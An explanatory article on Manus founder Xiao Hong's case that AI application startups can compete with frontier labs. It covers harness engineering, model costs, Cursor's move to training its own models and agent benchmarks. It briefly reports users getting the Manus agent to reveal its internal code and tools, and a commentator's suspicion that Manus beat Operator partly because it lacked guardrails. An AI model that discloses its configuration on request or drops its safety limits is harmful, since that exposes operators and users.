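# Xiao Hong's case that application startups can compete with frontier AI labs

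## Who is Xiao Hong, and what does he claim?

Xiao Hong (肖弘), also known as Red Xiao, is a Chinese software entrepreneur and the chief executive of Butterfly Effect, the company behind the AI product Manus. Manus, launched in March 2025, takes a short instruction, such as to screen résumés or plan a trip to Japan, and carries out the task on its own computer. Butterfly Effect pays other companies to use the main AI models behind Manus instead of training them itself. Some of those companies sell competing products, but Xiao has argued since at least January 2024 that a startup can do well under this arrangement.

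Model labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Few companies can afford to do this. Application companies sell products that run on AI models, usually ones that someone else trained. They pay to use a lab's model through an API, an interface that lets their software send text or images to the model and receive its output. The labs also sell their own products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, so an application company may well be competing with its supplier.

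Butterfly Effect is an application company, though it does train models a little. Xiao's co-founder and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, wrote in a post on 10 March 2025 that Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude and on fine-tuned versions of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba (cited in Rai, Zhu and Chan, 2025, *China’s Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead*). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own examples. It takes much less work than making a frontier model, and when Xiao talks about not building models, he means frontier models.

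### One task, from request to answer

Manus is an agent, meaning software in which a model plans a task and carries it out over many steps with tools such as a browser. For example, Xiao's team tested Manus during development by asking it how many animals appear at a particular moment in a YouTube video. Xiao told this story in a long interview, and 立委 (2025), a blogger who listened to it, recounts it in *Xiao Hong (Red)*.

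The question goes first to a program that Butterfly Effect wrote. Hyperdimensional's *Why Manus Matters*, a newsletter essay from the week after the launch, describes a virtual computer with a browser, a coding environment and other tools. Butterfly Effect published no detailed paper on its design at launch, but agents of this type generally work as follows. The program sends the model the question, some standing instructions and a description of the tools. The model's output names a next step, here opening the video's page. The program performs that step in the browser and sends back what is now on the screen, and the cycle repeats. In the test, Manus fast-forwarded the video to the right moment without being told to, then analysed the picture and gave its answer.

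Xiao's reaction, in 立委's English, was "You truly feel like you're creating a life." 立委 doesn't report how many animals there were or whether Manus got it right, so the story illustrates how the mechanism works but can't show how accurate it is.

Xiao distinguishes agents from chatbots by their feedback loop. In *Chinese AI agent Manus transcends chatbots, founder of start-up Butterfly Effect says*, Feng reports his explanation that a chatbot thinks and answers, while an agent also acts on its environment, collects feedback and uses that feedback as a new prompt. For longer jobs, Manus also makes a plan. One early user, the founder Yong Qian, told Rai and colleagues that it writes a task list, works through it one item at a time, fixes problems as they come up and asks questions if it needs new commands.

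The harness is everything in this story apart from the model: the virtual computer, the tools, the instructions, the memory of what has happened so far, and the code that runs the loop. Most of what Butterfly Effect makes is the harness. From outside, it can be hard to tell where the harness stops and the model begins. Hyperdimensional's writer saw Manus lose track of one task and fall into an infinite loop on another, and could not tell whether the models, the harness or a shortage of computing power was to blame, but guessed it was all three.

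A product like this is also called a "wrapper", a less polite term meaning that it passes the user's requests to someone else's model. A "thin" wrapper adds little of its own. The Chinese equivalent is "shell", which Xiao uses himself without apparent embarrassment. Some prominent commentators dismissed Manus as a Claude wrapper within days of its launch.

### Products on other companies' platforms

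By then, Xiao had been building such products for about ten years. ChinaTalk's *Manus*, a newsletter profile from March 2025, traces his career back to Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, where by his own account his "academic performance was quite poor" and he teamed up with more technical classmates to build tools around WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. In 2015 he founded Nightingale Technology and released Yiban Assistant, a tool for managing WeChat that received early funding from the investment firm ZhenFund. By 2019 he had moved to the enterprise side of WeChat with a second tool, Weiban Assistant. When a rival, WeTool, shut down in 2020, Weiban became the obvious replacement and investors made offers. A larger company, Minglue Technology, eventually bought it, giving Xiao his first big financial success.

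Both tools were useful only because people used WeChat, and Tencent owned WeChat.

He left Minglue in 2022 and, by Feng's dating, started Butterfly Effect two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Xiao says he "remained cautious" about AI that autumn, when others were already excited about OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Butterfly Effect's first product, Monica, was a browser extension, originally a sort of "ChatGPT for Google". In 立委's retelling, Monica improved on ChatGPT by using context. It could see that the user was reading an article and offer to summarise it, whereas ChatGPT users had to paste the article in.

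Poe, an app that offers several companies' chatbots in one place, influenced what Monica became next. Xiao told the January 2024 interviewer that Poe had been the fastest-growing product in the world after ChatGPT in March and April of 2023, and that it was essentially a shell around a big model. He told investors that anyone who could "perfect the shell", in ChinaTalk's translation, would still have something big. In the first half of 2023 Monica added all the major models because users wanted them. Monica's page in Google's store for browser extensions has listed 3,000,000 users and a choice of DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1, which come from three labs.

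Yiban and Weiban had both depended on one company. Monica depended on the labs as a group, since a user who lost one model could pick another from the menu. But it still had no model of its own, and it needed the browser made by Google, which also trains models. In early 2024 Xiao turned down an offer to buy the company from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The idea for Manus came from watching what other application companies did as models improved. According to 立委, Xiao describes this history as a series of products. Jasper, an early writing tool, had users fill in a form. ChatGPT let them type whatever they liked. Monica read the page they were on. Cursor, a programming tool, wrote code instead of just discussing it. An agent takes on the whole task and reports back. Each step required less from the user and let the software do more. Butterfly Effect began work on Manus in October 2024,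 partly inspired by Cursor, and opened an invitation-only preview on 6 March 2025.

The new product, Manus, depended on its suppliers more than Monica had. It ran on two model families, one of which was Claude, and Hyperdimensional notes that Anthropic does not allow the use of Claude in China. The company's engineers were in Wuhan and Beijing, but its main supplier barred the product from the Chinese market. Xiao had other reasons to sell abroad, since he thought the overseas consumer market was larger and commercially easier, but Anthropic's terms would have required it anyway.

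Investors have long objected to businesses like these because the platform's owner can see which add-ons people pay for and build the popular ones into the platform at no extra cost to the user. This has already happened in AI. Hyperdimensional gives the example of tools for analysing PDF files, which became unnecessary when the labs added the feature to their own products or the models got better. Xiao's remark about perfecting the shell reads like a reply to this objection.

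His own history gives him reason to answer it calmly. Tencent owned the platforms that Yiban and Weiban were built on, and he still found users, investors and eventually a buyer. Tencent later invested in Butterfly Effect. But this is the experience of one founder whose products survived. WeTool was in much the same business and did not survive, so its makers would presumably be less calm.

### What he said, and when

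Xiao often talks to the press, but most accounts of his views come from two interviews. He gave one in January 2024, when his product was Monica and Manus did not yet exist. ChinaTalk translated several passages of it, which are the closest thing in English to his own words on why he didn't build models.

The other is a three-hour conversation with the interviewer Zhang Xiaojun for Tencent News. Feng dates the conversation to February 2025 and its publication to the week Manus launched. Xiao was therefore defending application companies before the public had seen the product, not responding to the later jibes that it was a wrapper. The timing also made the interview good publicity for Manus, and Tencent, which owns the news site, had a stake in his company.

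The readily available written accounts of this conversation are second-hand. ChinaTalk translated some passages, mostly about recruiting, geopolitics and going abroad. For the argument about models and applications, the main English source is 立委's summary, dated 13 March 2025. 立委 is an open admirer ("I'd back him without hesitation") who mixes Xiao's points with his own jokes and opinions, and it is not always clear whose view a sentence expresses. For example, the verdict that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is at most half right about model companies crushing everyone looks like 立委's own. Interview quotations taken from this summary are a listener's English rendering, so they are good evidence of what Xiao argued but not of his exact words.

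More recently, on 29 September 2026, Xiao posted on Jike, a Chinese social network, that Manus had always been a "general agent", according to 凤凰网's *Manus创始人肖弘：Manus早于Codex和Claude cowork出现* (2026). He compared the business to selling computers. People may buy a computer mainly for work, he wrote, but one that couldn't play videos or games would be a bit dull.

### The position in four claims

Put together, the statements come to this:

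1. A startup should not train its own frontier model. In January 2024 Xiao attached a condition, saying he would not consider it "without sufficient business scale". A year later he told Tencent News that he had not considered it "from day one", because he wanted to work on applications, a field he thought still immature. The two versions are compatible, but the earlier one leaves a door open for a company that has grown large.

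2. It should build on models that other companies keep improving, and turn each improvement into something that users notice. He calls this the new Andy-Bill law, after Andy Grove of Intel and Bill Gates of Microsoft. On this view the labs are suppliers whose progress is good news, and 立委 has him warning against setting application companies and model companies "in opposition".

3. It wins on product, speed and knowledge of its users. Adding every major model to Monica because users asked for them is the product part. For speed there is his advice, again through 立委, to be "super aggressive" on finding oneself in the lead. Knowledge of users is partly a matter of data. He told the January 2024 interviewer that the private data and context which Monica's browser plug-in gathered would help to set the company apart from competitors, though he added that this "might not guarantee success".

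4. It should not assume that large companies will take everything. The line that gives the Tencent News interview its title is, in the English of Buteau, in *Lessons from Xiao Hong*, "The world is not a linear extrapolation". Xiao's complaint is about people who look at who is strongest today and project that forward, leaving out the way a new player can change the game for everybody else.

立委 reports that Xiao fully expects ByteDance and other giants to catch up quickly in agents. Xiao's last claim is only that there will still be room for application companies, not that they will beat the labs.

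It is also the claim he has the least control over. A founder can decide to ship quickly and not to train a model, but OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to leave startups any room. The improving models in his second claim also help these competitors, since a better Claude improves both Manus and Anthropic's own agent, and Anthropic's agent probably gets it on the same day or earlier.

Xiao has not obviously changed his mind since. Butterfly Effect agreed to a sale to Meta, but Chinese regulators forced the companies to undo it, and Butterfly Effect became independent again on 1 September 2026. Later that month it released Manus 2.0. 华侨网's *Manus重新布局中国市场，创始人发文* (2026) reports that the new version runs on Cascade, a framework Butterfly Effect built itself, which sharply reduces the number of tokens (the units of text that labs bill for) each task uses. The company says it is working with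 Chinese model makers on a planned Chinese edition. So it was still putting its engineering into the harness and getting its models from others. In October investors put in more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to 联合早报's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026).

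## Why does he think a startup should not train its own frontier model?

Xiao's reasons in January 2024 were commercial. He thought work on big models needed a certain scale of business, which his browser extension did not have. He also expected model services in China to merge completely with cloud computing, the rental of computers and software over the internet. Cloud companies would then adapt models for each customer, so a company like his would never need to learn how. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says he had discussed this with his chief technology officer.

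The cloud prediction has partly come true. Google sells its Gemini models through its cloud business, and Google Cloud's *一窥 AI 未来* (2025), a collection of advice for startups to which Xiao contributed, also promotes this arrangement. But his prediction was about China, and he went on to sell abroad. It also explains only why a startup needn't run models itself, not whether having a better model of its own would be worth the money. The point about scale has held up better and can be quantified.

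### The new Andy-Bill law

By 2025 Xiao had a more ambitious argument, based on an old computer industry joke, "What Andy giveth, Bill taketh away". Andy Grove's Intel kept making faster chips, but Bill Gates's Microsoft kept writing heavier software that used up the extra speed, so users often noticed little difference. In Xiao's version, as 立委 reports it, the model labs are Intel and the application companies are Microsoft. The labs supply stronger reasoning, and the application companies use it up in agents that plan, write code and call other services. The original joke was a complaint, but Xiao thinks this is how users benefit from a better model.

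A rough calculation shows why this could work for agents in particular. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, puts a typical Manus task at around 50 tool calls, which are steps such as opening a page or running a program. If one failed step ruins the task, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 8% of tasks. At 99% it finishes about 61%, and at 99.9% about 95%. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so their success depends less sharply on per-step accuracy. Even so, if another company improves the model by a few points, a useless harness could become worth paying for within months.

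Xiao therefore advises founders, half-jokingly, to predict the next model ability, build the application around it, and wait for a lab to release a model that has it. The application won't work until then, so a founder needs some way to tell a good bet from a broken product.

In an October 2025 webinar, Ji explained how the Manus team tests whether its harness is limiting the model (Zhang, *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*). The team keeps the harness fixed and swaps a weaker model for a stronger one. If the results improve a lot, the harness is probably ready for next year's models, because a weak model then may be as good as a strong one now. If the results hardly improve, the harness is limiting the model. Ji said the team ran such reviews every month or two and had rebuilt Manus five times since March.

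The analogy with Microsoft makes application companies look stronger than they are, though. Windows users had years of programs and files that tied them to Windows, whereas a Manus user can simply cancel a subscription. Intel also didn't sell an operating system that competed with Windows, while frontier labs sell products that compete with Manus.

### Product, speed and users

If a startup doesn't compete on the model, it has to be good at choosing what to build. Between Monica and Manus, Butterfly Effect spent about six months on a web browser with AI built in, then dropped it. The team couldn't say what the browser would give people that Monica didn't. AI Proem's *'Mens et Manus', the story of Manus. Its brains and hands*, a newsletter essay based largely on interviews with Ji, dates the browser work to 2025, but Manus launched that March, so 2024 is more likely.

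*What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?* (2026), a listener's notes on a long interview with Ji, adds technical reasons. The plan relied on small models running on the user's own machine, which were much worse than the flagship models in the cloud. The AI and the user interfered with each other's control of the computer. People did short tasks faster themselves, and they had to keep the machine awake for long ones.

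The team then saw people who weren't engineers using Cursor, the programming tool, to solve problems that had nothing to do with programming. They chatted with the AI and let it write the code. So Butterfly Effect moved the browser onto computers in the cloud, where an agent could work while the user did something else, and hid the code. This is the best example of what Xiao means by product and user insight, because the idea came from watching another application company's customers and model training would not have produced it. Dropping the browser also cost fairly little, since the company had no expensively trained browser model to write off.

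Speed matters more if opportunities don't last. A remark in Google Cloud's collection, which seems from the layout to be Xiao's, describes openings in AI as separate dots, dense early on and sparser later, as in the mobile internet. A startup that spends a year training a model could miss several openings.

Xiao's claim that Monica's user data would be a key asset is harder to assess. ChinaTalk notes that the free extension asked for permission to log keystrokes, so there was certainly plenty of data. Yao Shunyu, a model builder who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, has since made a similar case for context. In a January 2026 panel (transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*), he said that when someone asks an AI what to eat today, a stronger model barely improves the answer, but knowing the weather, the neighbourhood and what the person's spouse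 likes makes a big difference. However, his next example was a chat history from WeChat, which Tencent owns, and the company with the useful context is often a large one like Tencent rather than a startup.

Manus also seems to get less information about its users than Monica did. Ji said in the webinar that each session gets a fresh virtual computer, and that Manus stores a lasting preference only after the user approves it. He hoped to learn from corrections that many people make, such as telling Manus which font to use when Chinese characters display incorrectly in a chart. These corrections are useful, but a competitor could collect them too.

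### Ji's case against training

Ji bases his argument on his experience at his previous company, where he trained language models from scratch to extract facts from text and run a search engine on them. Each round of training and evaluation took a week or two, and the company still didn't know what customers wanted. He writes that his models "became irrelevant overnight" when OpenAI's GPT-3 came out.

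He chose context engineering for Manus, which means deciding what instructions, tools and memories to give a model at each step without changing the model itself. He writes that if progress in models is a rising tide, he wants Manus to be the boat, "not the pillar stuck to the seabed". This approach also lets the team ship an improvement in hours.

The lesson of the old company is less clear than this suggests. According to the interview notes, it also failed because of the data that established search engines already had, and because new devices arrived too late. Even with a perfect rented model, a startup might have lost to Google.

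Ji's other argument is what he calls the "model lottery". A startup that begins with the model doesn't know whether it will win, and even if it does, it may still have no product that anyone pays for. According to AI Proem, he also compared the company's product Monica to sashimi, which is only as good as the fish, and its product Manus to a cooked seafood dish, where the cook matters too.

Part of an application startup's work is deciding what to leave out. Early versions of Manus kept a written to-do list, and Ji estimates that in some tasks around a third of all actions were spent updating it. The team later gave the job to a separate planning agent. He told the webinar that the biggest improvements since launch had all come from simplifying and trusting the model more. This fits the Andy-Bill law, but it raises the question of how much work will be left for application startups, which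 tests of what the harness adds could help answer.

Manus also tries to limit what it pays for the model. Before each step, an agent sends the model everything that has happened so far, so in Manus the input is about 100 times as long as the output. Labs charge much less for input that repeats what they have just processed, because they can cache it. In July 2025 Ji gave the price of Claude Sonnet as $3 per million fresh input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. If a 50-step task sends an average of 20,000 tokens per step, the total is a million tokens, which cost $3 without caching and closer to $0.30 with very good caching. Putting a timestamp at the top of the instructions is enough to lose the discount.

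Ji said in October 2025 that the labs' better caches could therefore make their flagship models cheaper for Manus than free, open ones. He also liked being able to send coding to Claude, images to Gemini and hard maths to OpenAI. A company that has just paid for its own model is less free to do that.

### A hypothetical company

Suppose a company has 100,000 subscribers who each pay $40 a month. (Manus's plans run from $19 to $199, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.) Each subscriber runs 20 tasks a month, and the company pays a frontier lab $1.50 a task to use its model. Then the lab releases a better model that does the same task for $0.75. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the company had trained an equally good model itself and could run it for $0.50 a task.

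| | Cost per task | Tasks a month | Model cost per subscriber | Left from $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | $1.50 | 20 | $30 | $10 |
| New model | $0.75 | 20 | $15 | $25 |
| New model, heavier use | $0.75 | 40 | $30 | $10 |
| Own model | $0.50 | 20 | $10 | $30 |

With the lab's new model, the company keeps $2.5 million a month instead of $1 million, and it paid nothing towards the training. Training its own model would save another $5 per subscriber each month, or $500,000 in total. Fortune (2025) put the cost of building a cutting-edge system at tens of millions of dollars. If training costs $50 million, the company needs 100 months to earn it back, and the model will be obsolete long before then. If a model stays competitive for one year, the company needs about 833,000 subscribers to break even. Butterfly Effect had reportedly raised a little over $10 million when Manus launched,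 so Xiao's condition about scale was enough to rule out the idea.

The heavier-use row is less favorable to his case. People give a better agent more to do, and if they double their tasks at the same subscription price, the whole saving goes back to the lab. The company can raise prices or limit use, but it can't assume that falling model prices will turn into profit. Ji seems well aware of this. In the interview notes, he compares AI businesses to manufacturing, where costs rise with every unit, and AI Proem reports that Manus was spending hundreds of thousands of dollars a day.

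### The case for training

A week after Manus launched, Li Bojie, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI and a former Huawei employee, made the opposite case on a livestream (*AI Agent, Destined to Explode?!*, 2025). He argued for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. He said a company that knows an industry can use that knowledge to score the attempts, and so train a model that competitors can't buy. He also said that this takes less computing power than people think, and that in some specialised fields a small model trained this way beats a large one.

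Li had also compared Manus with OpenAI's Deep Research, a research agent, on reports in five fields. OpenAI's reports went deeper in most cases, and Li thought this was because OpenAI had trained its model for the job. This was one user's informal test, but it suggests that a harness may not be able to make up for a model's lack of task-specific training.

He also theorized that chip makers charge ten times their costs and labs another ten times theirs, so a $2 task might cost two cents for a company that owned both the chips and the model. The theory is very rough, and he weakened it himself by noting that DeepSeek charged about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic did for output. When labs compete like that, their customers get much of the saving without training their own models.

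Cursor is the stronger evidence because it actually did this. The company began as a heavy user of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. For Composer 2, released in March 2026, it started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese lab Moonshot. Moonshot confirmed this after reports about the model's origins, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes further training on a large body of data, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says that the data was mostly code and that the practice tasks closely imitated real Cursor sessions.

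*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, came third on one independent index of coding agents and second on cost per task. It costs $0.50 per million fresh input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones. The fresh price is a sixth of what Ji quoted for Claude a year earlier, but the cached price is two thirds of Claude's, and most of an agent's input tokens are billed at the cached price when caching works well.

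Cursor has also weakened Ji's argument about speed. It trains Composer on its customers' real interactions and ships an improved version several times a day, while Ji's training rounds took a week or two. Cursor has the advantage of working only in programming, where, as the investor Jennifer Li observes in Google Cloud's collection, results are easy to check and feedback comes quickly. Automated tests can't check a task like planning a holiday in the same way.

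Cursor then moved from adapting someone else's model to training one from scratch. In June 2026 it announced a model with at least 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI. *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports both the model and SpaceX's agreement to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock. By July the partners were aiming to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026). When the sale closed in August, Cursor (2026) said the benefit was access to computing power, which would allow stronger models that cost less to run.

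Li Bojie puts the price of one Nvidia H100 chip at $30,000, so 100,000 of them would cost $3 billion. Cursor's case shows that a successful application company may come to want its own frontier model. But even Cursor, which was very successful, needed a far richer partner to get one and gave up its independence in the process. Xiao could fairly cite that in support of his argument.

Yao's remarks on the January 2026 panel would have predicted something different. He thought that consumer products such as ChatGPT still did best when one company made both model and product and improved them together. For business products he saw the two separating. Companies pay for the best model because correcting a weaker one wastes their employees' time, and most product teams can't build the best model. They should build the tools and context around it. This is close to Xiao's own argument, from someone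 who makes models. (Lin Junyang, who leads Alibaba's Qwen models, told the same panel that he believed in "model as product".)

Manus does not fit neatly into Yao's division between consumer and business products. It sells subscriptions to individuals, like a consumer product, but they mostly buy it for work, so his reasoning about business products probably fits it better. However, his main example of separation was coding, and within eight months the best-known coding startup had joined a model maker.

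### Adapting an existing model

Cursor started by improving an open model, which costs far less than training one from scratch and is consistent with Xiao's position. Manus launched partly on fine-tuned Qwen models, though by October 2025 it had stopped using open models.

Ji told the webinar that the company had tried fine-tuning and found it "another trap". Training an agent by reinforcement learning usually means fixing the list of actions it can take and rewarding it for using them well. Then Anthropic's MCP, a standard for connecting outside tools to an agent, caught on, and Manus went from a short list of actions to an open-ended one. Training a model on the old list would have prepared it for the wrong task. Ji said that a company that trains for every possible tool is basically becoming a model company.

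This is a good reason to wait, but a weaker reason never to train a model. In the interview notes, Ji advises against building a foundation model "too early" and expects the line between model companies and application companies to blur as the top application companies develop their own model skills. Sacra estimates that Manus's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) reached $450 million in June 2026. A company of that size can afford to adapt a model, even if it can't afford 100,000 GPUs.

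钛媒体's *刚和扎克伯格“分手”，Manus就成了Meta的大麻烦* reports that Manus 2.0 currently chooses among Claude, GPT and other models for each task, and that the Cascade framework cut running costs by 32% in one test set-up that Butterfly Effect published. Such a saving weakens the financial case for adapting a model, but it doesn't reduce the risk of losing a supplier. OpenAI, for example, gave Cursor a date after which it would no longer supply its models. A startup that has downloaded an open model can keep its copy.

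## Is a product like Manus only a thin wrapper?

Within four days of Manus's launch, users asked the agent for its own runtime code and found that it used Claude Sonnet, 29 tools and Browser Use, another startup's software for controlling a browser. TBPN Digest (2025), a tech news digest, concluded that Manus was "built entirely" on Claude. Ji confirmed in a post on 10 March that Manus used Claude, but "entirely" was wrong because Manus also used the fine-tuned Qwen models.

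Calling Manus a thin wrapper can mean several things. TBPN Digest argued that the intelligence in Manus belongs to its supplier. Anthropic sells the same Claude to everyone, so a competitor can buy exactly what Manus buys.

Other critics thought the rest was easy to copy. Members of MetaGPT, an open-source agent project, published a free imitation called OpenManus within days and wrote on its GitHub page that the prototype had taken three hours. Sacra similarly worries about free agent frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGen, which let a company build its own agent instead of subscribing to Manus.

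The third claim is that better models will make the harness unnecessary. In *The Model is the Product* (2025), Alexander Doria argues that most startups selling "agents" really sell workflows, in which ordinary code sets the model's steps in advance. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to train a model for Deep Research to search, click and read. This moves the complexity from the product into the model, and Doria expects whoever trained the model to end up with most of the value, while the startups do free market research for the labs. He isn't a neutral observer, since he works at Pleias, a small company that trains models, and complains in the same essay that investors won't fund such companies. But he did predict that successful wrappers would have to start training models, as Cursor then did.

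Jasper, the early writing tool, is a good example of what he fears. In *Is the innovator's dilemma outdated?*, the blogger benn recalls that Jasper's chief executive said the company's own fine-tuned language models set it apart. Those models evidently didn't protect it. General models got better at marketing copy without any special effort from the labs, and Jasper is no longer a writing product.

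### Xiao's reply

Before Manus existed, Poe's growth had convinced Xiao that a well-made wrapper could be a large business. On this view, a product should be judged by whether it solves the user's problem, and someone who needs a finished spreadsheet doesn't much care who trained the model.

Even if this argument is right, Manus still pays to use other companies' models, and customers still need a reason to use those models through Manus. They have one only if Manus does the job better or more cheaply than the same model would elsewhere.

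Some early users thought Manus worked better than Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. In a ChinaTalk discussion the week after the launch, Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, said that Operator consistently failed to book a train ticket on Amtrak's website, while Manus managed it on the first attempt. Shawn Wang, who runs a conference for AI engineers, reported that members of his community had tested the two side by side and that Manus consistently won. However, the two products ran on different models, and Ball suspected that Manus did better partly because it had no guardrails. A lab with a reputation to protect could not easily copy that, but leaving out guardrails isn't much of an engineering achievement.

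### What a three-hour copy leaves out

A prototype like OpenManus can reproduce the basic loop of model, tool and result. The difficulty starts when people use it for real work. Sacra gives the example of asking Manus to compare 100 sneakers in a sortable spreadsheet. A few of the shops' pages will fail to load, and the harness has to detect this and retry, or the spreadsheet will have gaps. One shop may require a login, so the agent has to pause, let the user sign in, and resume where it stopped. By the sixtieth shoe, the history may be too long for the model to process, so the agent needs to have saved the earlier prices in a file. Someone also has to decide which model is good enough for copying prices, and when to stop spending money on a page that won't open.

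Mistakes in this kind of supporting code can badly hurt performance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. In the paper's own tests, a harness called OpenCode did badly with one model, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit.

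So a finished product takes much longer than three hours to build, but none of this work is secret. 钛媒体 reports that by September 2026 the features that had made Manus novel were standard at every AI company. The industry had caught up within about 18 months.

The charge that Manus is easy to copy is also in tension with the charge that it will soon be obsolete. Latent Space, Wang's newsletter, says Manus has "very little workflow engineering", meaning that it mostly lets Claude decide what to do. Doria's criticism of hand-written workflows therefore largely doesn't apply, since Manus has few of them for a better model to replace. But a competitor would also have less to build in order to copy it.

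### The launch scores

Manus's first evidence that it was more than Claude with tools was its score on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. GAIA has 466 questions with short, checkable answers, such as how many people enrolled in a particular acne trial according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. Manus reported these results at launch:

| GAIA level | Manus | OpenAI Deep Research |
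|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 86.5% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% |
| 3 (hardest) | 57.7% | 47.6% |

Manus ran the GAIA test itself, in the configuration that customers used, and took the Deep Research figures from OpenAI's blog. *New Chinese AI Agent Manus Is Said to Beat OpenAI's Deep Research* (Liu, 2025) called GAIA a third-party evaluation, but only the questions came from a third party.

Manus's lead over Deep Research on GAIA was also smaller than a later comparison suggests. Steel.dev, a site that tracks scores, lists Manus at 86.5% overall and Deep Research at 67.4%, but 86.5% is Manus's score on the easiest level alone. Weighting Manus's scores by the number of public GAIA questions at each level (53, 86 and 26) gives it about 73% overall. OpenAI got Deep Research to 72.6% by combining 64 attempts at each question, which takes much more compute.

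By April 2026, the top two systems on Steel.dev's list were tied at 92.4%, and most of the top entries combined models from several labs. This fits Xiao's idea of choosing among suppliers. But one of the two leaders came from Alibaba Cloud, whose parent company trains its own models, so startups aren't the only ones who can do it.

### Paid freelance projects

Outsiders ran a more demanding test in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Each came with a brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people judged each agent's attempt, and the majority decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's.

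Manus came first with 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got 2.1%, GPT-5 got 1.7%, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent got 1.3%. Out of 240 projects, 2.5% is six and 2.1% is five, so Manus led by one project.

The judges also compared the agents' work directly, which is more informative here because it includes the failed projects. On an Elo scale, like the one used in chess, Manus scored 509 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 441, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. A gap of 68 points means judges would prefer Manus's work about 60% of the time. Sonnet ran in a harness the testers supplied, so this is some evidence that Manus's harness was better than a competent outsider's. It isn't conclusive, because Manus may also have been using other models.

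The lead didn't last. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public ranking, looked like this in July 2026 (some lower entries omitted):

| Agent | Projects completed to standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.9% |
| Manus 1.5 | 2.5% |
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% |

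Manus had announced that version 1.5 finished an average task in just under four minutes instead of 15. Customers presumably liked the speed, but 1.5 completed no larger a share of these projects than 1.0. Version 1.6 Max completed one more project. Manus 2.0 came out after this ranking.

The top three scores aren't directly comparable with Manus's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the testers ran these models in the labs' own coding harnesses, gave them up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticised the work until the first one had fixed it. They also raised the budget from the standard limit of $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

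These results still support Doria's view. The score nearly doubled from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 in the same harness, so the cause must be the better model, the bigger budget or both. But the harness includes a critic agent, which the Center for AI Safety found improved the results, and an application company could build such an agent too.

### The same model in different harnesses

Finding out what a harness contributes requires keeping the model fixed and changing only the harness. Liu and Han did this with seven models and three widely used coding harnesses. They also repeated runs without changing anything, because an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

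On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, roughly the same share as running the same harness again. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 tasks depending on the harness, and a small Qwen model solved 10 to 15. No harness was best in general, but the choice did matter for some models. OpenCode beat another harness by 14 points with one DeepSeek model, but trailed by 8 to 9 points with a different Qwen model on a larger set of tasks.

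*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has a similar result for three open models on 642 tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in success, and the harness explained 0.3%. The gap between harnesses also seems to shrink as models improve. In the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on one coding test range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 is 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that difference may come from the two models rather than the harnesses.

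These results look bad for anyone who sells a harness, but most of the tests are about programming. Labs train their models heavily on programming, and the work is unusually easy to check. Liu and Han also tested spreadsheet editing and data analysis with one DeepSeek model, and the harnesses' average scores were within about a point of each other. But their agents had no web access, which much of Manus's work depends on. GAIA includes web browsing, so tests on it are more relevant.

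Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three harnesses: a simple loop, one that planned before acting, and one that divided the work among a planner, a worker and a reviewer. On the middle difficulty level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst, excluding runs affected by a software bug. Counting those runs as failures, the gap was 14 points. For GPT-5.5 it was 6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but on these questions the strongest Claude model gained the most with the affected runs excluded.

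The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two, so planning may not explain the difference. This hardly matters for the wrapper question, since tools are part of the harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) also tested models on GAIA in two harnesses. DeepSeek V3 scored 36.4% for $29 in one and 28.5% for $77 in the other.

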